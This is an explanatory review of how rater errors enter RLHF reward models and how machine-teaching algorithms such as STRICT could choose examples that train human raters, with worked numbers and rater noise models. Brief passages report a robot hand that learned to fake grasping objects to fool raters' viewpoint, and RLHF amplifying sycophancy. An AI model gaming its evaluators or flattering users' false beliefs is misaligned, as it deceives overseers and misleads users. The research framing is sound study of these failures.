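# Choosing examples to teach human raters so that their preference labels train better reward models

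## How preference labels train a reward model, and how raters' errors get in

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly the large language models behind chatbots, on people's judgements of their outputs. A rater, who works for pay or takes part in a study, reads two answers to the same request and records which is better. The pair of answers is called a comparison, and the recorded choice is a preference label. Developers gather many thousands of these labels and fit a separate model, the reward model, which predicts raters' choices by scoring answers. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly on the reward model.

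In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) divide RLHF into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting the reward model, and training the AI system against it. They credit a 2017 paper with popularizing the current form of the method. A rater's mistake enters at the first step and affects the other two. Developers could avoid using raters where a program can check the answer, as with a sum or code that has tests. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert says that preferences are used where there is no right answer to check against, such as when judging which of two poems about a goldfish is better, and that people can usually pick the better of two answers long before they could write it.

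### From a choice to a score

A reward model takes a request and an output and returns one number. The usual link between those numbers and raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams from match results:

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B)=\sigma(r_A-r_B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The chance that a rater chooses A is the logistic function of the gap, which is A's score minus B's score. The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a chance between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1.39 gives 80%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only gaps matter, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. The gap can be calculated from the share of raters who choose A by taking the logarithm of the odds. If 80% choose A, the gap is ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39.

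Training needs a measure of how badly the current scores fit the labels. This is the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

$$L=-\ln\,\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$$

or, in words, the negative logarithm of the chance that the reward model gave to the choice the rater actually made. If the model gave A an 80% chance and the rater chose A, the loss is 0.22. If the rater chose B, it is 1.61. Training adjusts the model's parameters to bring down the average loss over all comparisons. Were a single comparison to receive thousands of labels, the average would be lowest where the predicted chance equals the observed share.

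Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that each comparison in open datasets usually has only one label. They calculate that if between 30% and 70% of raters prefer one answer, estimating that share to within ten percentage points would take 28 to 97 labels per comparison, depending on the confidence level. A reward model can learn from one label per comparison because it does not estimate each output's score separately. It is a neural network that maps features of the text to a score, so a label on one answer changes the scores of all similar answers. Raters' errors spread in the same way, because the model can reward any feature that chosen answers tend to have, even if nobody wanted it rewarded.

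*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions about raters under which the formula holds. Every output has a fixed true value. Each rater adds a personal bias to the value of each output and chooses the output with the larger total. The difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution centred on zero and is independent from one comparison to the next. Other formulas use a different distribution or let raters differ in reliability. The centring on zero matters most, because it means that raters' biases, however large, favour no kind of output over another.

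### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Suppose output A is short and correct, output B is long and padded, and 80% of careful raters would choose A. That share corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39. If 10% of labels flip at random because raters misclick or lose attention, A keeps 90% of its votes and gains 10% of B's, so its share falls to 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.74. The reward model then learns a smaller gap of ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05, but it still scores A above B.

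This is random error, which has no pattern and averages out over many labels. A flip rate of ε shrinks the share's distance from one half by a factor of 1 − 2ε, here from 30 points to 24, but the share stays on the same side of one half as long as ε is below one half. Being as sure as before that A leads takes roughly 1.9 times as many labels. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank outputs correctly to pick the best of several, and on that view the smaller gap does little harm.

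Anyone who knows the flip rate can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which is closely related to RLHF but trains the chatbot on the labels without a separate reward model. The corrected loss is 1 − ε times the loss on the recorded label, minus ε times the loss on the reversed label, all divided by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 50% the divisor is zero, because such labels hold no information. The same text puts the flip rate in most real labelling between 5% and 20%, which is best read as a rule of thumb. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) tested corrections of this kind much harder, by deliberately flipping 20% and then 40% of the labels.

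Systematic errors follow a rule, unlike random slips. Suppose that half of the labels come from raters who have stopped reading closely and choose the longer output. B is longer, so A gets only 80% of the remaining half, or 40% of all labels. The inferred gap is ln(0.40/0.60) = −0.41, and the reward model ranks the padded answer above the right one. Collecting more labels makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the ranking. A's observed share will typically be within five percentage points of 40% with 100 labels, and within half a point with 10,000. In this example, the reward model prefers B once more than 37.5% of labels come from raters who choose by length.

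The raters' error also affects how the reward model scores new outputs. In a second comparison, identical except that the better output is also the longer one, the same raters choose the better output 90% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.20. A reward model that can detect both quality and length fits the two comparisons perfectly by adding 0.90 points for being better and 1.30 for being longer. It will use the same point values for every new output it scores.

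Casper and colleagues describe a robot hand that people trained by judging two-dimensional images of it. The hand learned to place itself between the raters' viewpoint and the object, so that it looked as if it were grasping the object. Adding more raters would not have helped, because they would have seen the same images. Casper and colleagues also note that asking raters to pick text that satisfies certain constraints can bias them all towards evasive answers. Psychologists have catalogued many such patterns. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list context effects (an irrelevant third option shifts the choice between two others), anchoring on a number seen earlier, and stopping the search at the first acceptable option. They add that hardly anyone has applied this literature to judgements of open-ended text.

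*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) shows that effects on raters' labels shrink as more data is collected if they are independent and centred on the true preference, but a persistent shift in one direction remains, even if raters don't influence one another. The paper hypothesises that the strain of long exposure to distressing material could cause such a shift, and offers a plan to test this but no data.

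Patterned errors don't always do serious damage, though. Simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) concentrated label flips along a feature unrelated to the true preference. When the features followed a bell curve, the direction of the preference was estimated as well as it was under random flips. A separate test with skewed features was harder. How much a rater habit tilts the scores therefore seems to depend on how the favoured feature is distributed in the data, as well as on how many raters have the habit.

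Training the chatbot enlarges any bias in the reward. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) start from a standard idealised result, in which a fully trained system multiplies each output's original probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales, where r is the reward and β measures how hard training pushes. With the reversed gap of 0.41, the odds of the padded answer against the right one rise by half at β = 1 and more than sevenfold at β = 5. They prove that sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what a user already believes, grows exactly when agreement with a false belief is positively correlated with the weight $e^{\beta r}$, and they trace that correlation to raters who favour agreement. In their experiments, such reward gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration.

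### What a label can be wrong about

The 20% of careful raters who chose B have not been counted as mistaken so far, and they may not be. They may value thoroughness over brevity and choose B again after an hour's thought. If 74% of labels favor A, the raters' preferences may split 80 to 20 with 10% of labels flipped by mistake, or 74 to 26 with no mistakes. The inferred gap is 1.05 in both cases, and the labels alone cannot show which is true.

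In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list "biased and context-sensitive judgement" and "plural and contested values" as separate bottlenecks in human supervision. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns against merging the two, because one moderate answer can hide that people's judgements cluster around incompatible values. Training raters to agree could hide the clusters too. Whether training overrides values in this way is a question for the experiments on preference raters.

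To call a label wrong, someone must check it against a reference standard, which can take three forms. The first is a known fact, such as whether the code runs or a date is correct. This is the most reliable standard, but it covers the least of what raters judge. The second is an expert's verdict, which covers more but is influenced by the expert's own habits. The third is the rater's own considered judgement, meaning what the same person would choose with more time and better information. Only this form suits matters of taste and value. It is slow to collect, and Lambert notes that preferences drift during and after labelling, so the standard itself may change.

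Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, checked raters' answers against facts and expert verdicts. They had 416 raters judge 3,957 items, from factual questions to signs of deception in an AI system's behaviour, and used only datasets whose reference answers were at least 90% accurate. The pooled answers of three-rater committees, working without AI help, matched the reference answers on 62.5% of the items. This result doesn't give a general error rate, because the researchers chose tasks that both people and models find difficult, and some of the reference answers must be wrong too.

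### Four remedies

Developers who distrust their labels can discard some of them, combine several raters' votes, hire different raters, or teach the raters they already have. The toy comparison shows how teaching differs from combining votes. The rows below give the share of labels for A (short and correct), the inferred gap, and the chance that a majority of three independent raters picks A.

| Condition | Share for A | Inferred gap | Majority of three picks A |
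|---|---|---|---|
| Careful raters | 80% | 1.39 | 90% |
| 10% of labels flip at random | 74% | 1.05 | 83% |
| Half of labels go to the longer output | 40% | −0.41 | 35% |
| Teaching cuts that habit to a fifth of labels | 64% | 0.58 | 70% |

Pooling repairs random error and makes the length habit worse, because a majority vote strengthens whichever side already leads.

Filtering labels with a reward model can remove useful comparisons, because the model has already learned the raters' habits. Lin and colleagues train a first reward model on all the labels, discard the comparisons to which it gives small score gaps, and train again on the rest. They report better reward models from less data, and a check with GPT-4 as judge supports them. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels less than half the time in the fifth of comparisons with the smallest gaps, and 83% of the time in the fifth with the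 largest. But of the two toy comparisons, with gaps of 2.20 and 0.41, the filter would drop the second, which is the only one where the longer response is worse. Methods that look for flipped labels directly can also flag many sound ones. In the simulations for *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, two rival detectors caught nearly every flip but also flagged between 14% and 37% of the sound comparisons, and no method could undo flips on close calls.

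Choosing raters who don't have a habit that causes errors works if there is a test for the habit, but it also selects for opinions. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's practice of picking raters who agreed with its researchers, which makes the researchers' judgement the standard for a correct label, whether or not anyone intended that.

Teaching tries to change the rule a rater uses to compare responses. That rule, stated or not, is the rater's hypothesis (for example, "longer is better"), and the rule the teacher wants in its place is the target hypothesis. The teacher draws examples from a teaching set, a small stock of comparisons with trusted labels. As the last row of the table shows, the order comes out right once the habit falls below the tipping point, even if some of it remains. But if the target hypothesis is wrong, every rater learns the same systematic error.

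*Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, calls the wider problem systematic human error. It says that raters have idiosyncratic expectations, limited attention, cognitive biases, flaws of reasoning and moral blind spots, and it sets the task of designing a process that keeps these out of the training signal. The agenda lists eight sub-problems, including weighting labels by the rater's confidence, pooling labels, having raters discuss before rating, and giving raters help from weaker AI systems. None of the eight is teaching by chosen examples, although one includes the question of whether people can learn how much time a choice deserves.

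AISI makes two assumptions that matter for teaching. The first is that outputs have "some in-theory knowable ground truth quality", even if nobody can see it immediately. Labels can be called wrong only under this assumption, which sets aside disagreement over values. It is reasonable for code and medical advice but doubtful for poems. The second assumption is that the AI system knows more about the task than its raters do. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) likewise argues that human approval does not indicate correctness on tasks that are hard to supervise. The labels that most need improving are on comparisons that nobody has settled, and a teaching set cannot include those.

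The case for teaching therefore depends on evidence about four questions. The first is whether an algorithm with only a guess at how people learn can choose examples that teach faster than random ones. The second is whether the formulas for noisy and inconsistent raters describe real raters well enough to guide that choice. The third is whether anyone can find out which rule a rater is using, even if the rater can't state it. The fourth is whether, after a few dozen examples, a rater labels held-out comparisons (ones not used in the teaching) better, and by enough that a reward model trained on the new labels ranks outputs better.

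## The theory of choosing teaching examples

Machine teaching is the inverse of machine learning. The teacher already knows the rule and looks for a few examples that will lead a particular learner to it. To choose them, the teacher needs a learner model, a formula for how the learner's hypothesis changes after seeing an example and its correct label. Nobody knows the true formula for a human rater, so it matters most how much of the gain over random examples remains when the assumed formula is wrong.

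### A learner who never slips

Goldman and Kearns worked out the basic theory in the 1990s for a very simple learner. The learner holds a list of possible rules, checks each one against every example, and strikes off for good any rule that gives the wrong label. Teaching is complete when only the target hypothesis is left. The teaching dimension is the smallest number of examples that gets there, which Chen, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching*, write as

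$$\mathrm{TD}(h^*,\mathcal H)=\min_{Z}|Z|\quad\text{such that}\quad \mathcal H(Z)=\{h^*\}$$

where $\mathcal H$ is the list of rules, $h^*$ is the target, Z is a set of labelled examples, and $\mathcal H(Z)$ is whatever remains of the list after Z.

Suppose a rater has to learn that answers of up to 617 words are acceptable and longer ones are not, and the cut-off could be anywhere from 1 to 1,000. A learner who picks the questions can halve the range each time and needs about ten. A teacher needs two examples, one of 617 words (acceptable) and one of 618 (too long). Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, explain the difference in bits, where one bit halves the remaining possibilities. A learner who can't predict the answer to a question gains at most one bit from it on average, but a teacher knows the answer in advance and can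 pick an example that rules out far more than half. In the paper's simulations of a robot learning a reward from pairs, the robot needed about 1.6 rounds per feature when it chose its own pairs and about 0.8 when an ideal teacher chose them.

Some rules take more examples to teach. If each of 100 wrong rules disagrees with the target rule on only one comparison, and no two disagree on the same one, the teacher has to show all 100 comparisons.

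A teacher who knows how a particular learner picks among the surviving rules can sometimes do better still. Ma, Nowak and colleagues (2018), in *Teacher Improves Learning by Selecting a Training Subset*, study a learner who puts the cut-off halfway between the two nearest examples with opposite labels. With n random examples, this learner's error shrinks like 1/n. A teacher who selects from those examples the pair that lies most symmetrically around the true cut-off reduces the error to the order of 1/n². *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation* (2025), which treats a lawyer's choice of test cases as a form of teaching, cites a related result that two examples are enough to teach any linear rule to a support vector machine, the many-feature version of the halfway learner. However, this approach relies on the learner choosing the way the teacher expects. The most symmetric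 pair may lie far apart, and a learner who doesn't choose the midpoint could put the cut-off anywhere in between. The pair at 617 and 618 words, by contrast, works on any learner who drops contradicted rules.

A learner who knows that someone picked the examples on purpose could also learn from the choice itself. To keep the teacher and learner from simply agreeing on a code, theorists require that for any two candidate rules, the teaching set of at least one contains an example that the other gets wrong. Liu and Li (2026), in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, prove that under this condition teaching never needs more examples than the VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which the candidate rules can produce every possible combination of labels. For rules that add up ten weighted features, the limit is ten examples. But a rater could benefit only by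 knowing which examples the teacher would have used for every other rule. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of how people correct software that marks regions in images, warns that the benefit can disappear when the teacher behaves differently from what the learner assumes.

The main problem with Goldman and Kearns's learner is that it strikes off rules permanently. A rater who misreads one example, and so thinks it contradicts the right rule, can never recover that rule. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) models such mistakes by giving each check of a rule against an example its own error rate. Its smallest case has two rules and two examples, with a 10% chance of error when checking a rule against one example and 20% against the other. After seeing only the easier example, the learner singles out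 the right rule 81% of the time. After seeing both, a learner who strikes rules off succeeds only 71% of the time, because each further check is another chance to lose the right rule. A prudent learner, who picks the rule that seems to fit the most examples, succeeds 89% of the time after seeing both.

For the prudent learner, Telle and colleagues prove that more examples never hurt, as long as the chance of an error is below one half and the same for every rule. They also tested the idea on GPT-5-nano, a small language model, with divisibility rules such as "multiples of 7". Examples that the model rarely misjudged taught the right rule with a failure rate below 10%, while choosing examples without considering misjudgements could lead to failure rates above 50%. At least for this model, examples that were easy to check worked better than ones that were informative only in theory.

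### A learner who holds on, then jumps

Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014), in *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, had already given up the perfect learner. Their algorithm, STRICT, chooses examples for online workers who sort images, and they tried it on such workers as well as in theory. In their model the learner draws a first hypothesis at random from a list, with starting chances $P_0$, and keeps it for as long as the examples agree with it. When an example contradicts it, the learner jumps to another, with chances

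$$P_t(h)=\frac{1}{Z_t}\,P_0(h)\prod_{\substack{s\le t\\ h\text{ wrong on }x_s}}\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha h(x_s)y_s}}$$

Here $x_s$ is the example in round s and $y_s$ is its correct label, +1 or −1. A rule h turns an example into a number. The number's sign is the rule's label, and its size is the margin, or how sure the rule is. $Z_t$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

Each example that a rule gets wrong multiplies the rule's weight by a factor below one half, while examples it gets right leave the weight unchanged. A larger value of the parameter α makes this factor smaller. With α at 2, a rule that was wrong by a margin of 1 keeps 0.119 of its weight, and a rule that was wrong by a margin of 0.2 keeps 0.40. With α at 5, the rule that was wrong by 1 keeps 0.007. As α approaches infinity, a contradicted rule loses all its weight, which gives Goldman and Kearns's learner as a special case.

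Singla and colleagues also use $P_t(h)$ as the chance that the learner holds rule h after t examples, whether or not the learner has just jumped. Strictly, this is true of a learner who keeps a contradicted rule with a probability equal to the factor and jumps otherwise. The learner they describe jumps at every contradiction, which produces a somewhat different distribution. The formula's predictions are therefore approximate even if people learn exactly as described, though this doesn't undermine the algorithm.

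### Picking the examples one at a time

The teacher wants the learner to make few mistakes. After a set of examples A, the learner's expected error is

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{err}\mid A]=\sum_{h}P(h\mid A)\,\mathrm{err}(h,h^*)$$

where err(h, h*) is the share of the teaching set on which rule h and the target disagree. The teacher fixes a tolerance ε, say 10%, and looks for the smallest A that brings the expected error down to it.

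Finding that smallest set is NP-hard, meaning that every known method for solving it exactly can become impractically slow as the problem grows. Singla and colleagues prove this using set cover, the problem of finding the fewest overlapping groups that together include everybody. Each example is a group, and the rules it contradicts are its members. In two of their tasks, the teaching set had 160 images, and there are more than 2 quadrillion ways to pick ten of them. The search is no easier when learners make mistakes. Telle and colleagues give a method for finding the best k examples for such learners, but its running time grows with the kth power of the number of candidates. They show that k has to stay in the exponent unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

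STRICT therefore aims at a slightly different quantity, which drops the rescaling:

$$F(A)=\sum_{h}\big(P_0(h)-Q(h\mid A)\big)\,\mathrm{err}(h,h^*)$$

Q(h | A) is the weight of rule h before division by Z. F multiplies the weight that the examples have removed from each wrong rule by the damage that rule does, then adds up the results. Unlike the true error, F always has diminishing returns (it is submodular), because an example removes less weight from a rule that other examples have already reduced. Greedy selection, which repeatedly adds the example that raises F the most, is therefore guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the highest value possible with the same number of examples.

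The algorithm is short:

1. Start with no examples.
2. For every example in the teaching set, calculate F with that example added.
3. Add the example with the highest result.
4. Stop when F(A) reaches the starting error minus $P_0(h^*)\,\varepsilon$. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Choosing ten examples out of 160 takes at most 1,600 calculations. The stopping rule is safe because no example contradicts the target $h^*$, so it keeps its full starting weight, $P_0(h^*)$. Rescaling then multiplies the other weights by at most $1/P_0(h^*)$, so the learner's error is at most the difference between the starting error and $F(A)$, divided by $P_0(h^*)$.

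Theorem 1 bounds how many examples this takes. STRICT reaches an error of ε or less in at most

$$\mathrm{OPT}\!\left(\tfrac{P_0(h^*)\,\varepsilon}{2}\right)\ln\frac{1}{P_0(h^*)\,\varepsilon}$$

steps, where OPT(e) is the smallest number of examples with which any teacher could get the error down to e. If a quarter of learners start out with the target and the tolerance is 10%, that comes to 3.7 times what a perfect teacher would need to reach 1.25%, a much stricter goal. So the guarantee is loose. Its use is in ruling out disasters, such as a greedy choice that wastes example after example.

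Theorem 2 covers linear rules, which add up weighted features and take the sign of the sum. The learner's error falls below a tolerance ε within $8\ln^2(2/\varepsilon)$ examples, which is 72 for a tolerance of 10% and 225 for 1%. The theorem is attractive because this number grows slowly as the tolerance shrinks. An intermediate result in the proof also depends on the length of the list of rules, but only through its logarithm, so a list ten times as long adds about 18 examples to the bound.

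Theorem 2 has a demanding condition. The rules sort the examples into groups within which each rule gives every example the same label, and each group must contain at least as many examples as the bound. Four rules can produce up to sixteen groups, and 72 examples in each would make a teaching set of more than 1,100, which few people would call small.

Both theorems also assume that the learner follows the formula and that the teacher knows α. Simulations suggest that a rough estimate of α is enough. Singla and colleagues set the teacher's α anywhere from 1 to 5 for simulated learners whose true values were 1, 2 and 3, and the teacher did about as well as one who knew the right value. A teacher who treated these learners as perfect did much worse. But every simulated learner followed the formula, so the results are weak evidence about people who learn in some other way.

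### Turning a comparison into a classification example

STRICT teaches people to put single items into one of two classes, and a rater compares two outputs. Subtraction closes the gap. Write φ for the list of an output's features (its length, how confident it sounds, and so on) and set

$$x=\varphi(\text{first output})-\varphi(\text{second output})$$

with a label y of +1 if the first output is better and −1 if the second is. A rule is a list of weights w, one per feature, and h(x) = w · x is the weighted sum of the differences. A positive sum means "choose the first". Mirenzi and Admoni treat pairs in the same way: each one cuts the space of possible weights in two, and the learner keeps the side that agrees with the teacher. If the outputs swap places, x and y both change sign and nothing else happens, unless the rule includes a constant term. Such a constant is a habit of choosing whichever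 output comes first.

The factor in STRICT's update is then the Bradley-Terry formula, with α · h(x) as the gap between the two scores. When an example contradicts a rule, the update multiplies the rule's weight by the probability that a reward model with the rule's parameters would have assigned to the correct choice.

### Four rules and ten comparisons

An invented example shows the whole procedure. Suppose that raters use one of four rules, each equally likely at the start: choose the correct output (the target), the longer one, the more confident one, or the one with more formatting. The teaching set has ten comparisons, of which four teach nothing because all the rules get them right. The other six are of three kinds:

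- Pair A contradicts "longer" only, and there are three like it.
- Pair B contradicts "more confident" and "more formatted", and there are two.
- Pair C contradicts "longer" and "more confident", and there is one. Its correct output is shorter and more hesitant than its rival but has more formatting.

"Longer" is therefore wrong on 40% of the teaching set, "more confident" on 30% and "more formatted" on 20%. The expected error before teaching is the average of the four rules' error rates, 22.5%. Let α be 2 and every margin be 1, so that a contradicted rule keeps 0.119 of its weight.

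The greedy method first picks the pair with the largest value of F. Pair C gives 0.154, because it removes 0.881 × 0.25 of weight from each of the rules with errors of 0.4 and 0.3. Pair B gives 0.110 and pair A gives 0.088, so C goes first. In the second round, pair B adds 0.052, because "more formatted" still has its full weight. Pair A would add only 0.010, because C has already removed most of the weight from "longer". With a tolerance of 10%, the teacher stops once F reaches 0.225 − 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.200, so it stops after C and B, when F is 0.206.

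| Rule | Error | Before teaching | After C | After C and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (target) | 0% | 25% | 44.7% | 79.8% |
| Longer | 40% | 25% | 5.3% | 9.5% |
| More confident | 30% | 25% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| More formatted | 20% | 25% | 44.7% | 9.5% |
| Expected error | | 22.5% | 12.7% | 6.1% |

The share of "longer" rises after pair B, although B has no bearing on that rule, because B reduces the share of "more formatted" and rescaling distributes the difference among the other rules. STRICT uses F instead of the rescaled error to avoid such side effects.

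Two comparisons picked at random would leave an average error of 16%. A teacher who assumed these raters were perfect learners would consider C with B and A with B equally good, since either set contradicts all three wrong rules, and would think two examples were enough. But A with B leaves an error of 8%. With a tolerance of 5%, STRICT would add pair A as a third example, reducing the error to 3%. Raters who switch rules at every contradiction would have a lower error than the table shows, about 4% after C and B.

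### Watching, forgetting and explaining

STRICT fixes the whole sequence of examples before the rater sees any, whereas an adaptive teacher chooses each example based on the rater's answers so far. Chen and colleagues prove that adapting doesn't reduce the number of examples needed in the worst case if the learner might move to any rule the examples haven't ruled out, or ranks those rules in a fixed order of preference. In both cases, the teacher has to eliminate every rule the learner likes at least as much as the target, and those rules are the same whichever rule the learner currently holds.

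Seeing the learner's current rule lets a teacher use fewer examples when the learner's next rule depends on the current one and ties leave several next rules possible. In one case studied, the hypothesis is one or two rectangles on a grid, and the learner prefers to move as few edges as possible. A teacher who can't see the learner's current guess then needs more examples than one who can, by a factor that grows at least as fast as n/ln n, where n is the number of grid cells inside the learner's first guess. People seem to revise their rules in small steps too. A rater who likes long answers may well pass through "longer, unless it is padded" before giving up on length, and a teacher who notices can choose the next example to address that intermediate rule.

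Watching the rater doesn't help if the teacher's idea of what the rater knows is out of date. Mirenzi and Admoni measure this lag in bits, as the amount of teaching that the learner has absorbed without the teacher's knowledge. For a learner who makes no mistakes, an example that should teach b bits teaches at least b minus the lag. In their simulations, four teachers who took turns without seeing one another's lessons needed about 1.1 rounds per feature, compared with 0.8 for fully informed teachers and 1.6 when the learner asked its own questions. When the learner began each turn by showing the teacher a pair chosen to correct the teacher's idea of what it knew, they needed about 0.95. Mirenzi and Admoni also ran a study with 101 people, but the people taught a simulated robot rather than being taught themselves, and the effects were small. Teachers face the same problem with raters who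 have read the guidelines or compared notes with colleagues.

STRICT's formula multiplies the same factors in whatever order the examples came, so the teacher only has to pick a set. If the learner forgets earlier examples, the teacher has to pick a sequence, and repeating an example can help. *Unlearn What You Have Learned* (Zhou, Nelakurthi and He, 2018) models a learner who shifts the weights of a linear rule a little after each example. A running sum of corrections determines the size and direction of the shift, and the correction from an example k steps back is multiplied by $\beta^k$. With β at 0.9, an example from five steps back keeps 59% of its original influence, and with β at 0.5 it keeps 3%.

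The teacher chooses the next example that will bring the learner's weights closest to the target's. That distance splits into two parts, usefulness (how much the corrections point towards the target) and diversity (how little they repeat one another). The teacher can't observe a person's weights directly, so it estimates them from the person's answers.

*Teaching Multiple Concepts to a Forgetful Learner* (Hunziker, Chen and colleagues, 2018) models how people learn and forget facts such as foreign words and the names of species. The chance of recalling an item halves at a regular interval after the learner last saw it. Each attempt at recall lengthens this half-life, and a correct attempt lengthens it more. For the harder items in the paper's simulations, the half-life is 8 steps after one correct answer and 2.8 after one wrong answer, so ten steps later the chance of recall is 42% after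 the correct answer and 9% after the wrong one. Finding the best schedule is NP-hard in general here too. A greedy schedule reaches at least 63% of the best possible score under the usual form of diminishing returns, but checking that condition is in general as hard as solving the original problem. A rule for judging answers is also not much like a word on a flashcard, and the model doesn't describe how someone half-forgets a rule.

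Suppose we add a crude decay to the invented example, in which the exponent on each contradiction's factor halves when the next example arrives, so that a factor of 0.119 becomes its square root, 0.35. Showing pair C and then pair B leaves an error of 12%. The opposite order leaves 9%, because pair C, which contradicts the two most damaging rules, is then the more recent example. STRICT's order, best example first, is therefore the worse one for this rater.

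A label lowers the weight of rules that choose the wrong output, but not of rules that choose the right output for a bad reason. An explanation such as "the second answer is better because the first gives a false date" lowers the weight of those rules too. It adds one factor to the formula for each rule, the chance of hearing that reason if the rule were true. Pair A alone reduces the invented raters' error to 18%. If its explanation is half as likely under each wrong rule as under the target, the error falls to 13%. A good explanation should also reduce the slips that Telle and colleagues worry about, because the rater knows what to check. These benefits depend on the rater understanding and believing the reason.

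### What preference data would have to supply

The teacher in all of these models knows the target hypothesis. But people use RLHF mainly where nobody can write that hypothesis down, for intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate", a phrase that *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) likewise starts from the fact that raters in practice have no access to the true reward, and it trains people in a way of judging. That looks like the more promising kind of target, because a teacher can know a rule such as "Check the factual claims before you look at anything else" without knowing which answer is better in every future comparison.

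Raters also have to be able to apply the target. In the invented example, the target is "choose the correct output", and two examples are enough to make most raters adopt it, but they don't give raters the knowledge to tell which output is correct. Telle and colleagues separate teaching for identification, where the learner only has to name the rule, from teaching for employment, where the learner has to use it and keeps making occasional mistakes. The two can call for different targets, and for raters who can't check facts, the best rule to teach may be cruder than correctness. A rater who tries to choose the correct output but misjudges correctness in 30% of comparisons will make more mistakes than one who goes by formatting, which fails on 20% of the teaching set and takes no expertise to apply.

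An incomplete list of hypotheses does more damage than a wrong α. Singla and colleagues estimated part of their list from workers' own labels, and any such estimate can miss a rule. Suppose the list omits a fifth rule, "choose the output that agrees with the user", which is as common as each of the other four and fails on three of the four comparisons that all the listed rules get right. Those three comparisons add nothing to F, so STRICT will never show them. After pairs C and B, the share of raters who follow the fifth rule has risen from 20% to 44%, because neither pair contradicts it. The teacher still calculates an error of 6%, but the true error is 17%. Two random comparisons would do only slightly worse, at 19%, and about half the time they would include at least one that contradicts the missing rule. With more examples, random selection does better than the greedy teacher, which can't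 get the error below 15%.

A cautious teacher could therefore mix some random comparisons in with the chosen ones, or add explanations, which can lower the weight of unlisted rules. Either would make teaching less efficient if the list were complete. Theorem 1 doesn't cover either approach. Estimating how often raters' real rules are missing from a list would require evidence about raters.

Labels need more care in a teaching set than in ordinary preference data because each one has a larger effect. If the label on pair C were reversed, C and B together would move 80% of the raters to "longer" and raise the expected error from 22.5% to 35%, so one bad label out of two would leave the raters worse off than no teaching. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the standard assumption in reward modelling that a label is a random draw from the preferences of a whole population. On that view, a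 single label is not enough to tell a rater that their answer is wrong. A teaching set would need either comparisons on which nearly all careful judges agree or many judgements on each comparison.

STRICT also requires that one rule on the list fit every label in the teaching set. Singla and colleagues met this requirement by choosing the rule with the fewest errors as the target and discarding the examples that disagreed with it. For images of butterflies and moths, this removed a few odd examples. For preference labels, it would probably remove many of the comparisons in which two good qualities conflict, such as one between a kind answer and a blunt but more useful one, and raters would get no practice on those.

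## Which models of noisy and inconsistent raters fit real ones

A labelling model is a formula for how a rater whose knowledge stays fixed produces labels. A teacher needs one to infer which hypothesis a rater holds from the rater's labels, and later to tell real improvement from label changes that would have happened anyway. The candidate models attribute mistakes to lapses of attention, close calls, weak raters, hard comparisons or habits. Researchers have tested most of these models on human data, though seldom with hard tests.

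### Lapses and close calls

The simplest model has a rater who usually pays attention and otherwise flips a coin:

$$P(A\text{ chosen})=(1-\lambda)\,p+\frac{\lambda}{2}$$

Here p is the chance that an attentive rater chooses A, and λ is the lapse rate. Christiano and colleagues assumed a lapse rate of 10% in their 2017 paper on RLHF. A rater who lapsed that often but never erred when attentive would be right 95% of the time, however close the comparison.

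Boltzmann choice makes mistakes depend on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(A\text{ chosen})=\sigma\big(\beta\,(r_A-r_B)\big)$$

In the Boltzmann choice model, the parameter β represents the rater's rationality. When β is 0, the rater guesses, and when β is large, the rater almost always chooses the output with the higher score. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case where β is 1. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, call Boltzmann choice the dominant model in the field. They concede that it misses much of human decision-making, and suggest that it works because people make more mistakes when two options are nearly equal in value.

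| Labelling model | Correct at a gap of 0.5 | Correct at a gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% lapses, otherwise always right | 95% | 95% |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 62% | 95% |
| Boltzmann, β = 3 | 82% | over 99.9% |
| Boltzmann, β = 1, with 10% lapses | 61% | 91% |

Christiano and colleagues used the combination in the last row. A developer can measure lapses from errors on obvious comparisons, because a Boltzmann rater rarely makes them, but also needs close comparisons to measure rationality.

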